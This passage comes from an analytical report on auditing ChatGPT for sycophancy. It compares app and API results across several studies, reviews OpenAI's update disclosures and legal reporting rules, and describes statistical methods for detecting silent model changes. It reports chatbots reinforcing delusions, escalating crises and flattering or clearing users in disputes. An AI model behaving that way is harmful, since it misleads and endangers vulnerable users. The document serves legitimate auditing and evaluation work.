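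An auditor who used only the alias would therefore have thought ChatGPT was more dangerous in these conversations than it was. More than half of the overall gap came from reinforcing delusions, and 6% came from sycophancy, which the graders defined as overt praise or flattery. It would be wrong, then, to report that GPT-4o was more sycophantic through the API.

This arithmetic treats the two conditions as independent, although they shared their opening messages. If the messages that went badly through the alias also tended to go badly in the app, the uncertainty is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, for example, the overall gap would be about 3.8 standard errors and the sycophancy gap about 0.8. The published averages don't include the correlation, so a paired analysis would need the scores for each conversation.

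The finding that the app referred users to help 40 times as often as the alias is less reliable than it sounds. The alias's score of 0.02 over 280 turns adds up to only about six strength points, so one more referral of moderate strength would have cut the ratio from 40 to about 30. It is safer to say that the alias almost never referred anyone to help.

The gap also narrowed as the conversations went on. The alias began reinforcing delusions and escalating almost immediately, while the app started more cautiously and got worse. After turn 15 the two were about equally bad on both behaviours. A test of only the first five turns would have made the app look much safer than a test of the last five.

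With GPT-5, the differences were in the opposite direction. The app scored 2.26 on negative behaviours and the alias 1.95, a gap of only 0.4 standard errors. The alias scored higher on positive behaviours, 5.05 to 3.22, but that gap of 1.8 standard errors is suggestive at best.

### Weaknesses in the GPT-4o comparison

The two human graders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.195 for whether a reply contained sycophancy, but 0.73 for whether it referred the user to outside help, presumably because a crisis line is easier to recognise than excessive praise.

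Random disagreement mostly makes a real gap harder to see. Bias is more worrying, and the research assistants knew which model they were grading. They pasted the app messages into ChatGPT themselves, and their notes compare the models by name. Someone who expected the alias to behave badly might have flagged more of its faults. But the GPT-5 grader's instructions didn't identify the model, and Kirgis and colleagues got the same main results with its grades.

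The team reached the aliases through OpenRouter, a third-party service that passes requests on to AI companies. OpenRouter could have introduced differences of its own, for example by changing a default setting. It probably doesn't explain the result, because the team also used it for GPT-5 and found no similar rise in negative behaviours. But sending some of the same messages directly to OpenAI would have been a useful check.

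GPT-5 may have written some of the app replies attributed to GPT-4o. The API tests took place in early October 2025, when OpenAI had just begun rerouting sensitive messages, and the app tests may have overlapped with that change. In the app, GPT-4o showed more positive than negative behaviour in three of the five conversations that opened with mania or psychosis, but more negative than positive in all five about conspiracies. A router that reacts to distress but not to conspiracy theories would produce roughly this pattern. One research assistant also remarked that a GPT-4o conversation seemed more like GPT-5. But several app conversations began well and then deteriorated, and a router working as intended should have kept rerouting messages.

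All 14 openings also came from one existing benchmark, and ten of them concerned mania, psychosis or conspiracies. We therefore can't tell from the results how the app and the alias compared when someone wanted feedback on a business plan.

### GPT-5.3 looked worse in the app

Klem and Peters tested a more everyday kind of sycophancy on a much larger scale. They collected 57,000 replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The app replies date from April 30 to May 18, 2026. For ChatGPT, they compared GPT-5.3 Instant in the app with gpt-5.3-chat-latest.

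The researchers used ELEPHANT, a benchmark based on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. One set contained 1,000 posts whose authors Reddit users had blamed. Another contained 1,000 disputes, each told once from each side. They sent every prompt once through the API and three times through the app, always in a new conversation.

| Measure | What counted as sycophantic | gpt-5.3-chat-latest | GPT-5.3 in the app |
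|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirming the user's feelings or behaviour | 96% | 96% |
| Indirectness | Softening criticism or advice | 75% | 92% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's account of the situation | 63% | 93% |
| Moral sycophancy | Clearing the user on both sides of the same dispute | 20% | 45% |

The validation result is weak evidence that the app and the API behave alike. The API model validated the user in 96% of replies, so the app's rate could have been at most four percentage points higher.

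Moral sycophancy is the most convincing of the four measures. The model had to answer with only a verdict, so nobody had to judge its tone. Clearing both people in the same dispute is inconsistent regardless of who was right. The app cleared both more than twice as often as the API, and the app's rate stayed between 43.9% and 45.0% in the three runs.

The other three measures used a GPT-4o snapshot as the judge, and it agreed only weakly with people. Two human annotators checked 100 replies without knowing which model or access route had produced each one. They agreed about framing on 83 replies and found the problem in 30% of those. The judge found it in 52% of the same 83. The published rates imply that the judge missed 6 of the 25 replies that both people had flagged, and flagged 24 of the 58 that both had cleared.

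The gap between app and API replies would still be real if the judge had made the same mistakes equally often on both, but its error rates can't have been constant. A judge that catches 76% of real cases and flags a smaller share of the rest can't flag more than 76% of any set of replies, and this one flagged 93% of ChatGPT's app replies for framing. Either the framing problem was unusually obvious in those replies or the judge raised more false alarms on them. The check covered too few replies to show which, so the size of the 30-point gap is uncertain.

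Claude and Gemini also showed more moral sycophancy in their apps. DeepSeek showed less in its app, where it cleared both sides in 43.0% of disputes, compared with 82.3% through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that this may partly reflect Chinese norms of social harmony. That seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the same Chinese company offers both the app and the API.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which tests whether models endorse pseudo-science, reports a similarly extreme case. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast consistently gave a pseudo-scientific claim a score of about 75 through the API, while 13 of its 15 replies on the web gave it 0. In other comparisons in the paper, the web version was more permissive.

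### A second test of GPT-5.3

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chatbot systems on nine benchmarks, including one for moral sycophancy. Its data collection ran from March 6 to May 24, 2026, overlapping with the other study's, and the two studies had three systems in common. For moral sycophancy, it used 100 of ELEPHANT's paired disputes and ran each one five times through the chatbot interface and five times through the API.

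| Moral sycophancy | Klem and Peters: API | Klem and Peters: app | Wang and colleagues: API | Wang and colleagues: app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 20% | 45% | 32% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 11% | 21% | 14% | 33% |

Both teams found that Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic in the app than through the API. Wang and colleagues found slightly less sycophancy in the app for GPT-5.3, but the three-point gap could be due to chance. The two teams' API figures for GPT-5.3 differ by about 2.5 standard errors and their app figures by about 3, so their disagreement is unlikely to be the result of the smaller team drawing an unusual set of disputes.

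Account settings might explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts with memory and tools turned off, and OpenAI may give business customers different instructions from other users. The API figures may differ because OpenAI replaced the model behind gpt-5.3-chat-latest on March 16, ten days after this team began collecting data. The wording of the request could also matter, since GPT-4o's verdicts on the same kind of post changed when it was allowed to explain them.

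Whatever the cause, two careful studies tested the same named model on the same benchmark in the same spring and reached different conclusions about ChatGPT. It would therefore be risky to treat Klem and Peters' 24.2-point gap as a general estimate of how much API tests understate sycophancy in the app.

Across all nine ability benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that the API scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than the apps. The API models were also more consistent. Their answers were both right or both wrong in 96.9% of repeated comparisons, compared with 94.8% for the apps. The gap was much larger for GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, where it scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app.

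### Why the results point in opposite directions

Kirgis and colleagues found worse behaviour through the alias, while Klem and Peters found more sycophancy in the app. These findings are compatible because the studies differed in nearly every respect that could affect the results.

The two tests covered different models and were run about seven months apart. The alias looked clearly worse only for GPT-4o. With GPT-5, the app did slightly worse, though that gap may be chance. Even the same alias can behave very differently after two months, as gpt-5-chat-latest did in 2025.

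The studies also measured different behaviours. Most of the GPT-4o gap came from reinforcing delusions and escalating, which ELEPHANT doesn't measure. Kirgis and colleagues found no reliable gap in overt praise, the closest the studies come to measuring the same behaviour. Klem and Peters make a similar point about the earlier study, noting that it reported no statistical test of the sycophancy difference.

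Conversation length probably explains less of the GPT-4o gap than one might expect. A small early difference can grow over 20 turns, because the simulated user responds to what the chatbot has just written. But the gap was widest near the beginning, so a single-turn test might well have shown it too.

ChatGPT's app may be more cautious than the API when a user seems to be in danger and more accommodating when a user describes a quarrel. OpenAI has reasons to want both, since it faces lawsuits and bad publicity over users in crisis and wants everyday conversations to feel friendly. This difference would fit the results of both studies, but neither tested for it.

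### Are the apps more cautious about sensitive topics?

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested directly for extra caution. During one week in October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive prompts to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through both the apps and the APIs. The prompts covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other subjects such as violence and drugs. Some were questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square, and others were hateful opinions.

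The researchers compared the two replies to each statement and decided which was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or cautious. Two of them judged the replies together, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them separately. For ChatGPT, the answer depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | App more moderated | API more moderated | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 3 | 1 | 96 |
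| GPT-4o | 18 | 13 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 5 | 17 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps are consistently more restrictive because all three judges leaned that way. But the first two rows are weak evidence. If neither route were more moderated, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 13 would occur nearly half the time, and one at least as uneven as 3 to 1 more than half the time. The conclusion about ChatGPT therefore depends mainly on Claude's judgments, which agreed with the researchers' on only 14 of the 100 pairs.

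A separate classifier, trained to recognise moderated text, labelled an average of 82% of app replies and 58% of API replies as moderated across ChatGPT and Gemini. The gap came entirely from ChatGPT, whose rate was 86% in the app and 26% through the API. Gemini's rate was higher through the API (89%) than in the app (78%).

The length of the replies may have influenced the automated judges. ChatGPT's app replies averaged 2,752 characters, about twice the length of the API replies, so they had more room for warnings and disclaimers. The researchers also used the API's system prompt to tell the model to respond to the statement, but in the app they had to put that instruction in the user's message.

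The study identifies the OpenAI model only as GPT-5. OpenAI offered both gpt-5-chat-latest, which followed ChatGPT, and a separate GPT-5 for developers. If the API replies came from the developers' model, the study compared two models as well as two access routes.

### Finding out which layer is responsible

None of these comparisons can show what causes a gap between the app and the API. Moving from the API to the app changes the system prompt, tools, memory, routing and filters at once, and possibly the model. Kirgis and colleagues assumed that the alias and the app used the same model because OpenAI had described them that way. Klem and Peters state that their design can't show whether any particular feature was responsible.

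A better experiment would start with the API model and add one layer at a time. Wang and colleagues did part of this. They took versions of the app's system prompts that were circulating publicly, added them to their API requests, and repeated the tests. The effect on moral sycophancy varied widely:

| Model | API alone | API with system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32% | 44% | 29% |
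| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15% | 27% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 14% | 44% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 12% | 32% |

The prompt almost closed the gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking but created one for GPT-5.3. The resulting 44% for GPT-5.3 is close to the 45% that Klem and Peters found in the app. Perhaps their accounts received instructions similar to the circulating prompt while the Enterprise accounts didn't. This is a guess, but a team with both kinds of account could test it.

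The extracted copies of ChatGPT's system prompts in circulation may have been incomplete or out of date, but an auditor has to rely on such copies unless OpenAI provides the real text. The effect of system prompts is easier to study in Claude models because Anthropic publishes theirs. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that adding these prompts to API tests greatly reduced the rate of certain unwanted behaviours that Claude had picked up in training.

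Wang and colleagues also varied sampling settings such as temperature and found no significant effect on accuracy, but only on tests of social bias and common sense. For sycophancy, the best evidence comes from Klem and Peters, who repeated their API tests at a temperature of zero for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their conclusions about which gaps were significant stayed the same in all 12 comparisons. They couldn't do this for ChatGPT because the temperature of GPT-5.3 wasn't adjustable.

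A full experiment on ChatGPT would need something like these seven conditions:

| Condition | What it adds | Could an outsider run it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the API model with no system prompt | Yes |
| 2 | ChatGPT's system prompt | Approximately, with an extracted copy |
| 3 | Web search and other tools | Approximately |
| 4 | A fixed set of memories and past conversations | Approximately, by adding them to the prompt |
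| 5 | The router | No |
| 6 | The app's safety filters | No |
| 7 | Everything else: the ChatGPT app itself | Yes |

OpenAI would have to confirm that every condition used the same model weights, except where the router chose another model. Researchers would send identical prompts to all seven conditions at about the same time, so that an update couldn't affect only some of them. Wang and colleagues did this by holding every session until all were ready, then submitting the prompts within seconds of each other. Researchers would also run the first condition twice to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

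A fixed script of user messages would be the best starting point for testing long conversations. If a simulated user reacts to each reply, the app and API conversations soon diverge, and the later turns no longer test the same thing. A second round with a reactive user could then measure how much early differences grow.

Graders shouldn't know whether a reply came from the app or the API, so researchers would need to remove formatting that gives it away. Some differences are harder to remove. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which compares health answers from the app and the API, notes that GPT-5.4 Thinking in the app always displayed a short preamble about its approach, which the API replies lacked. Researchers should decide before they start whether to score such text, because users see it.

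Adding layers in a single order can still give a misleading answer if the layers affect each other. Suppose the API model clears both sides in 20% of disputes, and that this rises to 30% with the system prompt alone, 22% with memory alone, and 45% with both. If researchers add the prompt first, it seems to account for 10 points of the rise and memory for 15. If they add memory first, it seems to account for only 2 points and the prompt for 23. Testing all four combinations shows that 13 of the 25 points appear only when both layers are present. Three layers would need eight combinations and five would need 32, so researchers would probably test every combination only for the layers that seemed to matter.

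Researchers would also need nearly 1,400 disputes per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% between two conditions, if they treated the conditions as independent. They would need fewer if they used the same disputes in every condition and analysed them as pairs.

OpenAI could run this experiment on its current models, but it's too late for outsiders to run it on chatgpt-4o-latest. Without OpenAI's help, outsiders could still run conditions 1 to 4 and condition 7. Any gap between conditions 4 and 7 would combine the effects of the router, the filters, errors in the copied prompt, and any difference between the model in the app and the one behind the alias.

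## Deciding when an update calls for a new test

A test result for ChatGPT may stop being true when OpenAI changes the model, its instructions or another part of the app. Testers can't repeat a large study every day, so they need a way to decide when a new round is worthwhile. They might act on an announcement from OpenAI, a report that OpenAI is legally required to publish, or a change in their own repeat measurements. Announcements are the easiest to follow, but OpenAI hasn't announced every change.

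### OpenAI's promises after the April update

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI listed the changes it would make after the sycophantic update. Four of them matter most to outside testers:

- OpenAI would announce updates to the models in ChatGPT even if it thought them subtle.
- It would explain the known limitations of smaller updates, as it did for major launches.
- It would let problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, block a launch. This would apply even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
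- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its checks before deployment.

The release notes show how far OpenAI has kept its promises to announce updates and state their limitations. This table covers the main changes to existing models from May 2025 to May 2026. "Same day" means nothing in the entry suggests a delay.

| Date of change | What OpenAI changed | When the notes listed it | Known limitations given |
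|---|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2025 | GPT-4o's instructions for generating images | Same day | None |
| Around the start of June 2025 | Length of o4-mini's replies | Only the rollback, on June 6 | None |
| June 7, 2025 | ChatGPT's voice, for paying users | Same day | Occasional drops in audio quality, and unintended sounds |
| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant's replies to people in distress | Same day | None |
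| January 10, 2026 | Thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking | February 4 | The accidental cut, once OpenAI had fixed it |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality | Same day | None |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's tone and advice | Same day | None |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant's tone in follow-ups | Same day | None |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant's style | Same day | None about behaviour |

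OpenAI listed seven of these nine changes promptly, which is better than its record before April 2025. It was much worse at disclosing limitations, since only the voice update came with a list of known faults from the start.

The o4-mini case came five weeks after the promises. OpenAI broke its promise to announce updates, but its automated monitoring quickly detected more "content flags", and it withdrew the unlisted version. That monitoring might not have helped in April, because praise for a bad business plan is unlikely to set off a filter for harmful content.

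OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time and disclosed the change only 25 days later, when it announced the fix. A tester who noticed worse answers in mid-January would have found no explanation in the notes.

OpenAI announced the changes to GPT-5.2 Instant on time but described them vaguely. On January 22 it made the model "more conversational", and on February 10 it made the tone "more measured and grounded". The second update might have been a correction to the first, but OpenAI didn't say so. Someone studying sycophancy would have wanted a test before January 22, another between the two updates and a third after February 10.

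Sometimes a limitation appears in the notes only when OpenAI fixes it. On March 16, 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.3 Instant's use of teasers such as "You'll never believe…". It hadn't mentioned them in the model's launch entry 13 days earlier, and we can't tell whether it knew about them then.

Outsiders can't easily check the promise to block launches over bad behaviour, because a blocked launch leaves no entry in the notes. The promise to test for sycophancy is also hard to check there, because no entry up to May 2026 includes a sycophancy score.

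OpenAI publishes system cards only for major launches, so a low sycophancy score in one would apply to the version OpenAI tested before the launch, but might not apply to the one in ChatGPT a month later. GPT-5.2 Instant, for example, changed twice within three weeks. Before relying on such a score, a tester should check which version OpenAI tested, what it counted as sycophancy and whether the test included ChatGPT's system prompt.

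Kirgis and colleagues cite a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in which the plaintiffs used the GPT-5 system card to argue that OpenAI had tested too little for this kind of harm. That is one side's argument, but it shows that a published evaluation can be too narrow for a tester's question.

### Which announcements should prompt a test

The April 25 release note mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" but not flattery. A tester who retested after any announced change of manner would have caught the update on the day OpenAI finished releasing it, but one who waited for a warning about sycophancy would have missed it.

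A sensible rule is to run a new sycophancy test whenever OpenAI changes the default model or the router, or announces a change to a model's tone, personality, memory, system prompt or use of feedback. OpenAI's estimate of how large a change is should carry little weight, since the company expected the April update to be minor.

Some notices in the API changelog are more useful. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations, so developers knew which models and tasks to retest. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster with unchanged weights, which isn't a good reason to repeat an expensive sycophancy study.

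The entries for chat-latest are much less helpful because they omit how the new model behaves, so a tester has to treat each one as a possible change in sycophancy.

Changes to OpenAI's Model Spec also give testers something specific to check, although a new rule doesn't prove that the model has changed. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI added examples showing that a model should respond to delusions and mania by acknowledging the user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. It also added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant.

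### Whether the law requires a new report

Two sets of rules now require some AI companies to publish or file reports about their most capable models, but neither applied in April 2025. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement starting a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

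If OpenAI released a similar update today, these rules would help a tester only if the update were large enough to require a report and the report covered sycophancy.

#### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the Code's safety chapter as requiring a full risk assessment before a company releases a new high-risk model or makes "a significant update" to an existing one. Signatories also agree to report their assessments to the EU's AI Office.

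It isn't obvious that the April update would count as significant. OpenAI had added a new reward signal and noticeably changed how the model treated its users, which is a reason to count it. But the chapter is about *systemic risks*, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, and a company could argue that extra flattery didn't change its assessment of those.

ChatGPT's other layers are even less likely to trigger a report. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", although it also commits them to considering the context in which a model is used. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt on April 27 didn't alter the model, so it probably would not have required a new report, even though it could have changed the result of a sycophancy test.

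The Code's separate chapter on documentation, the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, commits companies to keeping their model documents up to date. An update like April's might well require a company to revise those documents, but they can describe a model's training and uses accurately without including a measurement of how much the model flatters people.

Companies that sign the Code must also report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies must also monitor research papers and media reports for incidents, and give outsiders a clear way to report them. An auditor who finds that a model has contributed to serious harm could use that channel, but output that is merely embarrassing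 probably wouldn't qualify.

An update like April's would therefore probably require a signatory to check its documents, and might require a revised safety report. Either way, the report would go to the AI Office, so outside testers couldn't count on seeing it.

#### California's SB 53

California's law is more useful as a public signal. It requires a developer that releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an older one, to publish a transparency report on its website, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The developer must publish the report before or at deployment, according to another firm, Morrison Foerster (2025). A tester could therefore learn of a major change on the day it happened.

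The phrase "substantially modified" is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how much retraining is enough. The case for counting the April update is fairly strong if the measure is how differently the model behaves, but weak if it is the scale of the training or a gain in dangerous abilities.

A report wouldn't necessarily mention sycophancy either. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe the law's target as "catastrophic risk", which Goodwin explains as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Such incidents include a model helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

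Harm from sycophancy usually doesn't fit this definition of a catastrophic incident. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 mental health crises linked to conversations with ChatGPT, but these involved separate people over many months, so they wouldn't count as a single catastrophic incident, however serious each was.

The law probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to reveal the April fault, even if it had been in effect, so the absence of a transparency report isn't a good reason to skip a test. A new report still justifies running one, because it means the developer considers the model new or substantially changed.

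### A reversal that OpenAI didn't explain

Repeat measurements can find changes that neither announcements nor legal reports describe. The best example concerns gpt-5-chat-latest, the alias that followed GPT-5 in ChatGPT.

Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from the original run of SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted for their study. They used only the 14 opening messages that both runs shared, and compared grades given by GPT-5.

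In August, the alias showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as positive behaviour, such as challenging false beliefs. By October, the positive behaviour was much more common. Someone who quoted the August result in October would have been wrong about which was more common.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Kirgis and colleagues describe the October gap as the same order of magnitude as the August gap, but in the opposite direction. Their human graders found a smaller gap in October, giving positive behaviour an average score of 5.05 per turn and negative behaviour 1.95, a ratio of about 2.6. There are no human grades for August for comparison.

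It is much more likely that OpenAI changed the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest, or something else about how it served that model, than that the testing method changed between the two runs. A general change in the simulated user or the grader should also have affected the scores of chatgpt-4o-latest, which behaved about the same in both.

OpenAI's October 3 update to GPT-5 Instant is a possible cause. OpenAI had trained the model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services, which are the kinds of behaviour that increased. The timing also fits, because Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests in early October.

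Neither fact proves that the update was responsible. OpenAI announced that the update was "starting to roll out to ChatGPT users" and didn't mention the API. The OpenAI changelog has no entry that autumn for a new model behind gpt-5-chat-latest. OpenAI could also have changed the alias in late August or September. Dated results from the weeks between the two tests would help settle this, especially results from October 2 and October 5.

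Safety benchmarks are useful even if a company can deploy something different the next day. The August result for chatgpt-4o-latest was still a good guide in October, and even an outdated result provides a baseline for the next test. Kirgis and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they conclude that attention to these benchmarks is "practically for naught" in that case. But testers can't tell which results still hold unless they repeat the tests.

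### Checking whether a model has changed at all

A full sycophancy test is slow because someone has to judge the replies. A quicker first step is to check whether the model has changed at all, and run the full test only if it has.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for this. The tester collects one set of replies from a reference model and another from the API, then checks whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same model. It works in four steps:

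1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from both the reference and the API. The replies can be short, with a limit of 50 tokens.
3. Compare replies to the same prompt, position by position, and count how often they match.
4. Check whether replies from the same source match each other more often than replies from different sources.

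The comparison in the last step produces a distance between the two sets:

Distance = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the API set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

Suppose two replies from the same source match at 24% of positions on average, while replies from different sources match at 18%. The distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. If both sets of replies came from the same model, the distance should be close to zero.

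To find out whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the tester pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. Repeating this many times gives the range of distances that chance alone would produce. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 0.12 or more, the model has probably changed.

In simulations with about ten replies per prompt, the method had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times out of four. The alterations included compressing a model to make it cheaper to run and adding a hidden watermark to its text. The method also often detected fine-tuning, and could do so even when the model had been fine-tuned on code and the test used Wikipedia extracts. An update on the scale of April's would probably have been detectable, although Gao and colleagues didn't test one like it.

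They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed significantly from those of Meta's published models. Each test cost less than a dollar.

#### Why ChatGPT lacks a reference

The Llama tests worked because Meta had published the models' weights, so Gao and colleagues could run the originals themselves. OpenAI never published the weights of ChatGPT's GPT-4o, and it offered no dated copy of most versions. Someone who wanted to know whether ChatGPT was still running the model of March 27, 2025 had nothing to compare the app with.

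A dated snapshot isn't a good substitute. A test comparing chatgpt-4o-latest with gpt-4o-2024-11-20 would probably have found a difference on any day in April, because the two were already different models.

Gao and colleagues also suggest using the same API at an earlier time as the reference. If a tester had saved 250 short replies from the alias chatgpt-4o-latest on April 20 and collected another 250 on April 26, they could probably have established whether the alias had changed that week. Both sets would have cost less than 50 cents in total at the alias's prices. As far as we know, nobody did this, so we still don't know whether developers received the April update.

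The method is harder to use on the app because OpenAI's terms forbid automated collection there, so someone would have to paste in 250 messages by hand for each round. A difference might also come from the system prompt, memory or a tool rather than the model. Any of these changes would matter to someone auditing ChatGPT as a product, but the test couldn't identify which had happened.

The test also can't show whether a change is good or bad. The distance from the old version could be large whether the model has become more honest or more flattering, so a large distance is a reason to run a sycophancy test but can't replace one.

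#### Cheaper ways to watch an API

Some APIs return *log probabilities*, numbers that show how likely a model assigned each possible next token to be. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to detect changes with very short requests. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token in return and recorded the log probabilities. The numbers vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages from different periods.

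In tests on five open models with small, deliberate changes, their method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones better than Model Equality Testing did. They estimate that a year of hourly sampling would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for the older method.

Researchers monitored 189 API services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 services run by OpenAI. One of those 19, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, showed no change from June to December 2025. This is good independent evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to leave that snapshot unchanged. But the researchers counted only large shifts, so they could have missed a small one.

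The result doesn't extend to every provider of the same model. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in a GPT-4o service on Microsoft Azure during the same months. Anyone who tests a "fixed" model through another provider should record which one.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses prompts where two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but with these prompts it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the model always picks the same token.

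To find such prompts, the tester sends many random ones three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Finding them took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs tested. The tester then records how often each answer appears and checks later whether those frequencies have changed. The method costs about one thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the model's text.

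OpenAI's newer models may not allow either shortcut. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model didn't support log probabilities or a custom temperature. Klem and Peters also couldn't adjust the temperature of GPT-5.3. Model Equality Testing needs neither feature as long as the settings stay the same, so it may be more practical for a current alias.

### How many replies a test needs

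The number of replies needed for a new sycophancy test depends on how small a change the tester wants to detect. For example, the tester might want to know whether the share of test messages that get sycophantic replies has risen from 20% in the last round to 30%.

The test might report a change when nothing has happened, and testers commonly accept a 5% risk of this. It might also miss a real change. With 80% power, it would detect the rise four times out of five.

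If *p*₁ is the old rate, *p*₂ is the new rate and *p̄* is their average, the number of independent replies needed in each round is approximately:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 20% and 30%, the average is 25%, and the formula gives about 293 replies per round. Smaller changes need many more:

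| Sycophancy rate in the old round | Rate in the new round | Replies needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 81 |
| 20% | 30% | About 293 |
| 20% | 25% | About 1,094 |

Detecting a change half as large takes nearly four times as many replies. A team that can collect only 100 replies per round can still detect a large change, but it shouldn't treat a nonsignificant result as evidence that the model has stayed the same.

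The replies also need to be independent. Sending 98 messages three times each produces 294 replies, but they contain less information than replies to 294 different messages. In Klem and Peters' study of the apps, all three replies to a prompt got the same score about three quarters of the time. Writing more messages is usually better than repeating a few.

Using the same messages in both rounds can reduce the number needed. Suppose that after an update, the reply changes from good to sycophantic for 15% of messages and from sycophantic to good for 5%. The sycophancy rate still rises by ten points, but a paired analysis would need only about 155 messages. The size of the reduction depends on how consistently the model responds to each message, which the tester can estimate by running the first round twice.

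If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team that tests every week will get two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changes. The team could confirm each alarm with a second round before publishing anything, or it could lower the risk to 1%, which would raise the number of replies needed from 293 to about 437.

### How often to test

The April update was fully deployed on April 25, and OpenAI began the rollback on April 28. For about three days, every ChatGPT user with GPT-4o had the faulty model. A team that tested once a week, on a random day, had about a 3 in 7 chance of testing during that period.

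Even a test at the right time might have missed the fault. If the update raised the sycophancy rate from 20% to 30%, a well-timed test using 293 replies had an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The chance of testing at the right time was 43%, so the team's overall chance of detecting the rise was about 34%. The true size of the rise is unknown, so these figures only illustrate how timing and sample size combine.

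| Time between tests | Chance of testing in a three-day period | Chance of detecting the rise | Replies per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 100% | 80% | 2,930 |
| 7 days | 43% | 34% | About 1,260 |
| 14 days | 21% | 17% | About 630 |
| 30 days | 10% | 8% | 293 |

Testing every three days is affordable through the API. At the $17.50 per thousand questions given earlier for chat-latest, a round of 293 questions would cost about $5 and a year of rounds about $625, plus the cost of grading. Through the app, someone would have to paste in nearly 3,000 messages a month by hand, compared with 560 for Kirgis and colleagues' entire study.

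Some faults last longer. The accidental cut to GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time lasted 25 days, so a monthly test of its reasoning had a good chance of falling within that period. The reversal in gpt-5-chat-latest was still visible when Kirgis and colleagues tested the model about seven weeks after the August run. Monthly tests are enough to find changes that last this long, but not to date them precisely.

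For a team with limited staff, a reasonable plan would be:

- Run a cheap change test on the moving alias every day or two.
- Run a full sycophancy test through the API every week, and also after any alarm or relevant announcement.
- Run a smaller test in the app every month, and on the same day as any announced change to ChatGPT's manner.

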